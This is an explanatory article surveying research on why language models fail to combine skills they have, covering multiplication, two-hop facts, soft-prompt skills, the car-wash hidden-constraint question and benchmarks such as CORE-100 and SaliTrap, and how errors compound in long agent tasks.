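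In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. A network trained only on problems and answers got fewer than 1% of the products entirely right. It learned the outer digits but not the middle ones, and a larger network did no better. Another network started with written steps, which the researchers gradually removed during training until it had to answer directly, and it got 100% of the products right.

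The successful network used attention to multiply pairs of digits and store the results at earlier tokens, where it could retrieve them for later columns. The ordinary network had learned only a partial solution that small adjustments to its weights could not easily improve. Bai and colleagues then also trained a network to predict the running total for each column, and it reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. The network was therefore already large enough, but ordinary training had not produced the method.

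### A missing procedure or a noisy one

Researchers disagree about whether a model that makes errors like these has no real algorithm or carries one out imprecisely. The answer affects how to fix the errors, because labels, checks and written steps can reduce noise, but a model that never calculates the necessary products needs different training or a tool.

Giving the model the procedure can separate the two explanations. Raju and Netrapalli did this for the Tower of Hanoi and for a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and accuracy still fell along the predicted curve as the tasks got longer, so not knowing the method cannot explain those failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on addition, however, became regular only after the prompt prescribed the steps, which suggests that it had not been using one consistent procedure before.

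Another test is to correct a single intermediate value and see whether the rest of the calculation works. Supplying the true carry to Qwen3-4B fixed most of the wrong digits, which would be unlikely if the model had no usable procedure for addition, so its errors are probably due to noise. Bai and colleagues' unsuccessful multiplication network had no such value to correct because it was not combining the digits that the middle columns require. This suggests that it lacked a procedure for multiplication.

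Wen and colleagues also compared two versions of a tiny network that other researchers had trained only to add. The partly trained version made errors near carry thresholds, as Qwen did. In the fully trained version, the internal states for different digits were much more clearly separated, so a slightly wrong estimate should be less likely to change the answer.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Adding angles on dials is an exact method if the dials are precise, although it is not how schools teach addition. A collection of rules about ranges and last digits can also give the right answer every time for the numbers it covers. But rules learned for whole two- or three-digit numbers cannot by themselves add forty-digit numbers, whereas a general procedure can be repeated for any number of columns. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one token per digit may work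 differently from those they studied. The leading models of late 2026 may differ from both. Their nearly perfect scores on 300-digit sums do not show how they add internally, because they could reason at length before answering.

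## Why two mastered skills can fail together

A model can solve each part of a problem reliably and still get the whole problem wrong. For example, giving the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* requires two facts, that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. A model may state both facts correctly when asked for each separately, but give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born.

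### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. A year later, *Faith and Fate* (2023) examined the limits of transformers, the type of network behind these models, on problems that combine several steps. The gap is the share of whole questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets every step right:

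gap = 1 − (both steps and whole question right) / (both steps right)

Suppose a model knows both facts for 200 books but gives the right year for only 130 when asked about the book. Its gap is 1 − 130/200, or 35%. Books for which it lacks one of the facts don't count, so missing facts cannot explain the gap.

However, a right answer does not prove that the model combined two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear in the same texts. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in training. Tests that don't exclude such questions may make the gap look smaller than it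 is.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured how often models fail a two-step task when they can do each step separately. It covered 18 kinds of task, some using facts and others using arithmetic or vocabulary, such as finding the opposite of "bogus" and translating it into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new case, and the model had to answer without writing any steps. When Llama 3 3B could do each step separately, it failed the combination 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. On six tasks, it got both the steps and the combination right in fewer than ten cases. One of these tasks was to take the remainder after dividing a number by 20 and double it, so that 891 gives 11 and then 22.

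Larger models generally did better. Across four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion, though the largest did no better than the 70-billion version. Reasoning helped some models more than others. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-R1 had one of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Khandelwal and Pavlick limited the reasoning models to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which may have cut some of R1's attempts short.

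### Two routes to an answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick used a method called the logit lens to see how a model reaches a combined answer. The method converts the numbers in a middle layer into word probabilities as if they came from the top layer. When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director did not appear at any layer.

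Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first route compositional and the second direct. Both can produce correct answers, and a task's accuracy was only weakly related to the route the model took (r² = 0.22). The route was more closely related to how the model represents words. Each word is represented by a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. If roughly the same shift leads from every film to its director's birth year, the model tends to take the direct route. This suggests that it has learned the link between film and year much as it would learn a single fact. If so, the direct route is of little use for combinations that training did not cover.

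The compositional route should be more flexible, but it can break down between the steps. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, plus two-step questions that drew on only 95% of the facts. In time, the network learned to answer new two-step questions, but only if the second fact came from that 95%. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, the network stayed near chance, although it could still recall that fact when asked directly.

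The network's lower layers had identified the intermediate entity, the equivalent of John Boyne in the book question, by layer 5. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about that entity. But when a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just turn it into output, so the upper layers had never learned to look up facts that appeared only in such questions.

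Zhang and colleagues fixed much of this by making the network use the same four layers twice, so that an intermediate result passed through the layers that handle ordinary input. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the smaller group and 84% when both did. With real facts in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%. These were small networks, and commercial models may fail for other reasons. But *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found something similar in GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B after extra training on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Zhang and colleagues' account would explain this if the models' original training had included the real facts in many combinations.

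### Skills that fit only the partners they were trained with

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a more severe version of the problem, involving skills instead of facts. The researchers taught small open models six ways of changing a string of digits. Each skill was a soft prompt, a block of 20 lists of numbers that takes the place of 20 tokens in the model's input. Training changed only these blocks, not the model's weights.

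One skill moves the first digit of a string to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each pair, so 66473782 becomes 66747328. In the one-call test, the model received the original string and the blocks for both skills, in the right order, and had to produce the final string immediately. In the two-call test, the model applied the first skill in one call and then applied the second skill to the result in another. The researchers ran the same comparison with six skills for editing a name or a total in a record.

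| Task and model | One call (%) | Two calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4 | 100.0 |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3 | 99.9 |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 88.2 |
| Digits, Gemma 3 1B | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6 | 100.0 |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 99.0 |

Two skills that each work 95% of the time should work together about 90% of the time (0.95²) if neither disturbs the other. Mean accuracy in one call was never above 7.6%, so occasional slips in the separate skills cannot account for the failures. (The 88.2% over two calls is low mainly because one skill failed to train properly. Without that training run, it is 98.1%.)

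A single call gives the model less computation than two calls, but this is unlikely to explain why the skills fail together. In a control experiment, the researchers paired the new digit skills with operations that the models had learned earlier and that had been present while the new skills were trained. Median accuracy in one call was 100% in either order. The models could therefore do two operations in one call, but not when the two blocks had never been present together during training.

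Part of the trouble was a skill's position relative to its digits. When the researchers left a gap of 20 empty positions between the two, 63 of 66 trained skills almost stopped working. They then retrained the skills with random filler inserted. On the smallest Qwen model, every retrained skill scored 100% alone and tolerated filler well, but the median accuracy for pairs was still 0.3%.

Training a skill alongside its partners worked, with median accuracy in one call reaching 98.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 95.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers then replaced each partner with another block that performed the same operation but came from a separate training run. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy fell to 12.7% on the smaller model and 0.5% on the larger one. The skills seemed to have adapted to the particular blocks they were trained with, rather than learning to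 work with any block that performed the same operation.

Repairing a pair could also damage the skills in it. When the researchers adjusted one block using eight examples of the combined task, that block's median accuracy on its own task fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%. Rehearsing the original task alongside the combined one kept that accuracy at 88.9% or higher, but took twice as many examples. Repairs also did not carry over to new partners. In one set of skills on the smallest model, repaired blocks reached 90.4% with the partners used in the repair and 10.4% with a new one, compared with 5.7% before any repair.

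These results apply to learned blocks in models of up to 7 billion weights, doing artificial tasks without a chain of thought. The researchers chose the replacement test after seeing earlier results, and none of the experiments on the models' internal activity identified a common cause of the failures. A chatbot's skills are spread through weights that developers trained together, so those skills may work together much better than these blocks do. The experiments matter most to developers who want to add separately trained skills to a model, because testing each skill alone would have missed almost every failure.

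### When the steps are weak too

Outside such controlled settings, a failure of combination is harder to tell from an ordinary mistake in one step. To separate them, *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the answers to more and more of the steps until it could finish a problem. In one example, the model had to work out how much Janet earns from selling eggs by adding up the eggs she uses, subtracting them from the total and multiplying the rest by the price. It failed on the original problem, and again when the prompt supplied the first sum. When the prompt also gave the number of eggs left, the model got the right answer, $18, so it could multiply but could not subtract and multiply in the same problem.

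An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion weights on school mathematics, harder mathematics and problems about time. They found that some skills that seemed reasonably strong on their own often limited models' performance on full problems. On time problems that required finding overlapping periods and counting free slots, Qwen2.5-7B solved 22% with help on the overlaps and 44% with help on both skills.

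This example is weaker than it looks, because Qwen had not mastered either skill. On its own, it got 18% of overlap questions and 29% of slot questions right. Another group of problems needed two unit conversions, two calculations with durations and an answer in a fixed format. When tested separately, Qwen got 70% of the conversions, 71% of the duration calculations and 70% of the formatting steps right. If the steps failed independently, it would solve only about 17% of the problems (0.70² × 0.71² × 0.70), but it solved 67% without help. The comparison is rough because the separate scores are averages over many different problems, but it suggests that much of what *STaD* measures is weakness in the steps themselves. The method remains useful for finding the step where help makes a difference.

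### What written steps recover

The looped network and the two-call test both feed an intermediate result back in as input. A chain of thought does the same with ordinary text. Once a model has written "John Boyne", it can answer the rest of the question as if a user had typed the name.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps recent commercial models, using 967 four-step questions with four possible answers each. In one, the model must pick the political party from the home country of *Candida*'s author that was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, there are 35 possible committees, and the party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael.

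| Correct answers (%) | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 |

GPT-5.4's result is a better test of answering without steps than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. When told to give only the answer, GPT-5.4 averaged 13 tokens per reply, while Claude averaged 611. Claude may therefore have written out its reasoning in both columns.

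Gu and colleagues also asked each step as a separate question. When models got all four steps right, they still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without writing out the steps. Writing them out added 21.9 percentage points, a little more than half of the gap to 100%. When models got three of the four steps wrong, writing out the steps made almost no difference, since it cannot supply missing facts. These figures are less precise because the questions were multiple choice, and a lucky guess makes the gap look larger if it is on a single step but smaller if it is on the full question.

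Gu and colleagues tested models from early 2026, so their results do not show how large the gap is in later models. For most users, the gap that remains when a model writes out its steps matters more than the gap when it doesn't, because current chatbots can reason before they answer. The gap without written steps matters when a model is in a fast mode or does not identify a question as having more than one step.

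### Training models to combine skills

Developers may not need to rely on prompts to make models combine skills if models can learn to do so. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on only single skills with reinforcement learning on only combined tasks, using Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training on single skills often improved those skills but did not reliably help the models combine them. Training on combined tasks substantially improved performance on those tasks and mostly maintained or improved the single skills.

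Researchers disagree about what a model needs before this kind of practice works. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning made models better at chains of three to five parts if they had first imitated solutions to two-part chains. The same training did not help models that had learned only the separate skills. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with work from 2025, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

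*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also supports the more optimistic view. It compared models first trained to imitate examples of separate skills with models first trained to imitate examples of the combined task. Both groups then received reinforcement learning on combined problems. The models that started with separate skills did better at every amount of initial training data, and less than 10% of the combined data was enough for them to learn to put those skills together.

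The results may conflict because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Three-part chains may have been too hard for the models in *Select and Improve* that had never seen a chain, and an easier first exercise might have changed the result. In all of these studies, though, the models that learned to combine skills had practised on combined tasks at some point. Such practice is practical for a few skills, but 100 skills already make 9,900 ordered pairs, and everyday jobs often need more than two skills.

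### Selection, order and a shared form

The two-call test worked so well because the researchers had already chosen and ordered the skills, and because the first result was a plain string of digits that either skill could use. A model that has to combine skills by itself must choose them, order them, and put each intermediate result in a form the next skill can use.

Models can choose the wrong skills even when the prompt demonstrates the right ones. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple tasks, each marked with a symbol. An asterisk meant replacing words with their opposites, so "Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign meant swapping the words, so "Sad Less" became "Less Sad". The prompts usually also contained a few examples with both symbols. The models then had to apply both operations, turning "Rich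 Humble" into "Proud Poor".

Models did better on the combined task when the prompt included more examples of it, but generally did worse when it included more examples of the simple tasks. With more simple examples, they were more likely to perform only one of the two operations. They seemed to match the question to whichever kind of example was most common in the prompt. Adding intermediate steps to the combined examples did not reliably help, because a model could connect a simple example with the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting each simple example as a combined one with a missing step, which showed where the simple task belonged in the sequence.

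The order of two operations can change the result. Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1,418, but doubling first gives 1,408. *When Skills Fail to Compose* also described the record-editing skills in ordinary documents with a procedure and two worked examples. With these documents, Qwen2.5-7B did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of 18 pairs that edited different parts of a record. The learned blocks had failed on all 18. But the documents did not solve the problem for any of the six pairs in which order changed the total, even though the prompt stated the order.

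Writing out every intermediate result does not solve these problems by itself. *VAKRA* (2026) tested models on questions that require a chain of tool calls. The models could read each tool's output, but they had to work out from it which tool to call next and what to enter. As the chains got longer, accuracy fell by more than 50% for every model except GPT-5.5.

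## Why models overlook facts they know in everyday decisions

Models can also get one-step decisions wrong. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The question has a hidden constraint, which is an unstated condition that decides the right answer. In this case, the car has to be at the car wash.

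### The car-wash question

Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one interface, repeated the question on a larger scale a few days later. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model had to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. In a single call, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Another 33 were wrong every time. The other 15 were inconsistent; GPT-5, for example, was right seven times.

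Some correct answers were not based on the need to have the car at the wash. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeats, it made the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

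People also did worse than one might expect. When the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, 71.5% chose driving. Random clicking could explain the wrong answers on its own only if 57% of respondents clicked at random. That is possible in a quick two-button survey, but some people probably made the same mistake as the models.

Newer models still disagree on the answer. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll that must be from April 2026 or later because it includes GPT-5.5, 36 models chose walking and 13 correctly chose driving. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 Pro chose driving, while GPT-5.5 chose walking. So did Claude Opus 4.6, which had been right ten times out of ten in February. Three of the 13 correct answers gave reasons unrelated to where the car was. Each model answered only once, so the overall split is more informative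 than any single answer.

The researcher Marina Danilevsky says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the car wash question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit, but most of the models in Opper's poll evidently had not learned it.

### How distance outweighs the constraint

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how models weigh the distance against the need to bring the car. They began with seven open models, whose exact probabilities researchers can read. Instead of letting a model write a reply, they made it answer immediately and compared the probabilities of the two words:

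s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. People can sensibly walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but they should drive to a car wash at any distance because the car has to be there. A positive score favours walking, so if that constraint decided the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance.

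In six of the seven models, it started well above zero and fell with distance, much as it did for coffee. The constraint lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount δ, which averaged between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) − δ

At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, which correspond to odds of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1 in favour of walking. The constraint greatly reduced the odds, but not enough to change the answer. The model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash.

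The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so a small shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. A test with only the car-wash question would have made it look much better than the other models at using the constraint.

Li and colleagues found similar curves for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop, each with a correlation of at least 0.80 with the coffee curve. Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that fall steadily will correlate. The tyre shop is also a doubtful example, because the customer has a flat tyre and shouldn't drive on it. The stronger evidence is that six models favoured walking to the car wash when it was close and changed their answer only when it was far away.

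These scores measure a model's immediate preference, which can differ from the answer it gives after writing some text. In Opper's ten repeats, which also required a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once.

### Two kinds of error

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car-wash test without considering that the car has to be there to be washed. Li and colleagues detect this by removing that constraint. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at a car wash 50 metres away can walk there, so a model that still recommends driving has applied a constraint that is no longer in the question.

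Let p_A be how often a model picks the action the constraint demands when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it picks the same action when the constraint does not apply. Selectivity is the difference between them, and balanced accuracy puts it on the familiar scale where guessing scores 50%:

S = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always recommends driving has a p_A of 1 and a p_R of 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18 across a range of everyday decisions. Its selectivity was therefore about 0.82 and its balanced accuracy was 91%, although it made no mistakes when a constraint applied.

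*BrainBench* (2026) points out that one viral question cannot show how widespread the failure is. Li and colleagues therefore built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which includes 142 everyday scenarios with hidden constraints. Fourteen models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst when an object, like the car, had to be in a particular place, averaging 61.5%. They averaged between 82% and 93% on each of the other four kinds of constraint, such as whether a shop is open or offers the service.

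HOB also has versions without the constraint, but they differ from the originals in many other ways. CORE-100, the more careful test, has 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the first version has a couch too heavy to carry and the second has a lamp instead. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the best action in each version and that action differed between the two. In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times. The last column of the table covers only the 16 scenarios in which an object must be in a particular place.

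| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A, object's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
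| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | |

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. A test containing only questions with a real constraint therefore overrates them all and would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth.

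Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human reference of 0.867, but its 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92, so it may not be more selective than people. The intervals for the next three models also include 0.867. The human figure is probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the pairs. The best models were therefore roughly as selective as people on these questions, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout were clearly less selective.

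The constraints that models missed were mostly about where an object had to be, although models applied absent constraints about equally often for every kind. Across all ten models, p_A averaged 0.73 for location constraints and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other kinds. Models varied widely on location constraints, with four scoring at least 0.96 and two of these making no mistakes.

Yet all four of those models chose walking in Opper's poll, perhaps because the poll used less reasoning. Chris Hay, another IBM researcher, told IBM that the models that fail are typically small or have their thinking mode switched off. His explanation would fit GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but GPT-5.4 Mini chose driving in the poll while the full GPT-5.4 chose walking. Li and colleagues used only each provider's default reasoning settings, so their study cannot show how much extra reasoning would help.

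### Noticing a problem and complying anyway

A model may also recognise that a request makes no sense and carry it out anyway. To study this, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise. One asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. Another asks how much change a shopper will get after paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens. The requests contain six numbers on average, so they look like ordinary calculations. A correct reply points out the problem and does not supply the calculation or plan.

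In SaliTrap results from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time, and eight models were below 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4% of the traps. CORE-100 offers the right action as one of two options, whereas SaliTrap requires a model to object to the request, so a model can evidently do well on one and badly on the other.

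These scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that at least one strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy to see through. They used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this selection, then tested the same four models. That may have lowered these models' scores relative to the others, although two of them still came first and second.

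GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early and complied anyway in 44.0% of all its replies. In about 7% it noticed only after starting on the numbers, and in 27.1% it noticed and refused. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time once it had noticed the problem, but their calculation leaves out the refusals. With those included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 56% of the cases in which it noticed (44.0 / 78.1). By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.7 complied in about 17%.

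Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models knew the relevant fact. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, removed the task, and asked only whether the impossible thing could be done. The models answered correctly between 90.1% and 96.5% of the time. This test was fairly easy, because the models had already recognised the problem and the answer was always "no". Testing cases in which a model never mentioned the problem would have provided better evidence.

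*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) provides some evidence that models overlook facts they know. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. The follow-up is a leading question, but it does not state that the car has to be at the car wash. The model could use what it knew about car washes once the conversation turned to the car.

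### Whether better prompts help

If models already know the relevant facts, a prompt that tells them to check for problems might be enough to make them use those facts. When Wu and colleagues told two models on SaliTrap to check first whether the tools and conditions in a request could do the job, GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 13.4% to 42.5%.

Li and colleagues found much less benefit on CORE-100. They tested four models with three prompts, which asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve comparisons, all registered before the analysis, showed a reliable gain. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by just 0.041.

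Differences in scoring could explain part of this disagreement. Every SaliTrap request is impossible, so the test cannot show whether a prompt also makes a model object to reasonable requests. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with a fourth prompt, not included in the twelve comparisons, which told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy hardly changed when a constraint did apply, so a test with only those cases would not have detected the harm. SaliTrap could check for this by adding matching requests that are possible, such as moving the sand in a bucket.

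The models tested on SaliTrap also had more room to improve. But GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the CORE-100 constraints about an object's place, and listing conditions raised its overall p_A by only 0.004.

The required answer format may be another reason. CORE-100 asks for the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that does no hidden reasoning must choose before it can list any conditions. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which do reason before replying, showed the largest changes across the four prompts, though not always for the better. On HOB, where models could answer freely, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of questions GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. GPT-5.4 improved both with and without a constraint, so greater caution alone cannot explain the gain. But Llama 4 Scout got worse when there was a constraint, and HOB differs from CORE-100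 in other ways, so the effect of the format remains a guess.

Jo's experiments also suggest that reasoning before answering matters. A short prompt that had Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised its score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. Telling the model that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway raised the score to only 30%. All 17 correct replies to the first prompt described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there.

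In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same short prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then put the four-step instruction inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a real interview-coaching product. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics", so it gave its conclusion before reasoning. In one reply from a separate manual test, the model first recommended walking, then went through the four steps, and finally told the user to drive.

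The order of the answer may not be the only cause. The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and reply in 30 to 60 words. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be there, even after the conclusion. Jo tested one question on one model and did not try moving the instruction or removing the competing ones. Still, developers cannot assume that a reasoning prompt that works by itself will work inside a finished product.

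Users can also state the condition themselves, but only if they already know which one matters. On CORE-100, Li and colleagues added a short clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", and Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the couch's fabric, made no difference.

### The frame problem and irrelevant details

Jo connects the car-wash question to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted programs to reason about actions using statements in formal logic. If a program is told only that walking to the car wash changes the person's location, it cannot deduce that the car stays at home. A programmer would have to add that, and also that walking does not change the car's colour, the price of petrol or anything else. Philosophers later used the same name for the broader problem of how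 to find the few relevant facts among everything one knows without checking each of them.

Language models largely avoid the original problem because they learn from text that cars stay where people leave them. The broader problem remains, and selectivity, which requires a model to use a fact when it matters and ignore it when it doesn't, measures a small part of it. Telling a model to consider more conditions can help it use relevant facts but make it worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. For instance, when GPT-5.4 listed conditions on CORE-100, it applied constraints that weren't present 4.9 percentage points more often.

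Earlier research studied how models handle irrelevant information in word problems. Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that one irrelevant sentence could substantially lower accuracy. *GSM-Symbolic*, which Mirzadeh and colleagues first released in 2024, includes the problem about Oliver's smaller kiwis. These problems state everything a model needs, so it only has to ignore the irrelevant information. In the car-wash question, it also has to supply an unstated fact.

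The two difficulties can make each other worse. In HOB, 19 scenarios come in three versions that differ in how strongly a detail such as a short distance points to the wrong answer. Average accuracy was 70.0% on the strongest version and 84.3% on the weakest. Wu and colleagues found that models avoided fewer traps when a request contained more numbers. This evidence is weaker because they compared different requests instead of adding numbers to the same one.

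### The objection that these are trick questions

IBM reports that some people on social media dismissed the car-wash question as stupid and unclear. They have a point, because people who ask whether to walk somewhere can usually do so. A cooperative listener might therefore assume that the car is already there or that the person only wants to ask about prices. The objection applies even more to SaliTrap, because Wu and colleagues deliberately disguised the problem in each request.

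However, most of the models' explanations do not support this charitable reading. In Opper's poll, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did suggest walking over to arrange the wash and fetching the car later. But most models that chose walking wrote about fuel, engine wear and parking time, as if they had been asked for the quickest way for a person to travel 50 metres.

CORE-100 answers the objection better because Li and colleagues excluded scenarios on which people disagreed. When a constraint applied, people chose the action it required in 96.5% of their ratings, so they did not find the questions misleading. The questions do sound somewhat artificial: people rated their naturalness at about 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 on average, and Li and colleagues lowered their minimum from 4 to 3 because no scenario would otherwise have met all the criteria.

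A model could avoid some of these mistakes by asking what the user means, but Hay thinks constant questions would quickly become annoying. How often it would need to ask is unknown, because none of these tests uses a representative sample of real requests. The harm a mistake does also depends on what the user knows. Anyone who starts walking to a car wash will soon realise that the car is missing, but someone who follows advice to use the cheapest copy shop may not learn that the shop can't certify documents until an office rejects the copy.

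## How errors build up in long tasks and whole jobs

A user can often catch a single bad recommendation before it does harm. Catching mistakes is harder with an agent, a model whose harness lets it take many actions in a row, because each action builds on earlier ones. One wrong step can spoil the next fifty, so a long job can fail even when every step is easy.

### How small failure rates compound

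Small failure rates compound over the steps of a job just as they do over the close carries in a long sum. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no repairs, will get through 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for length. If p is the success rate per step, the number of steps H that an agent can complete with an overall success rate of s is

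H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising that accuracy to 99.9% gives it an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the agent can now do jobs ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that flattening scores on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. By the same formula, though, even the better agent can take only about ten steps if the whole job has to succeed 99% of the time.

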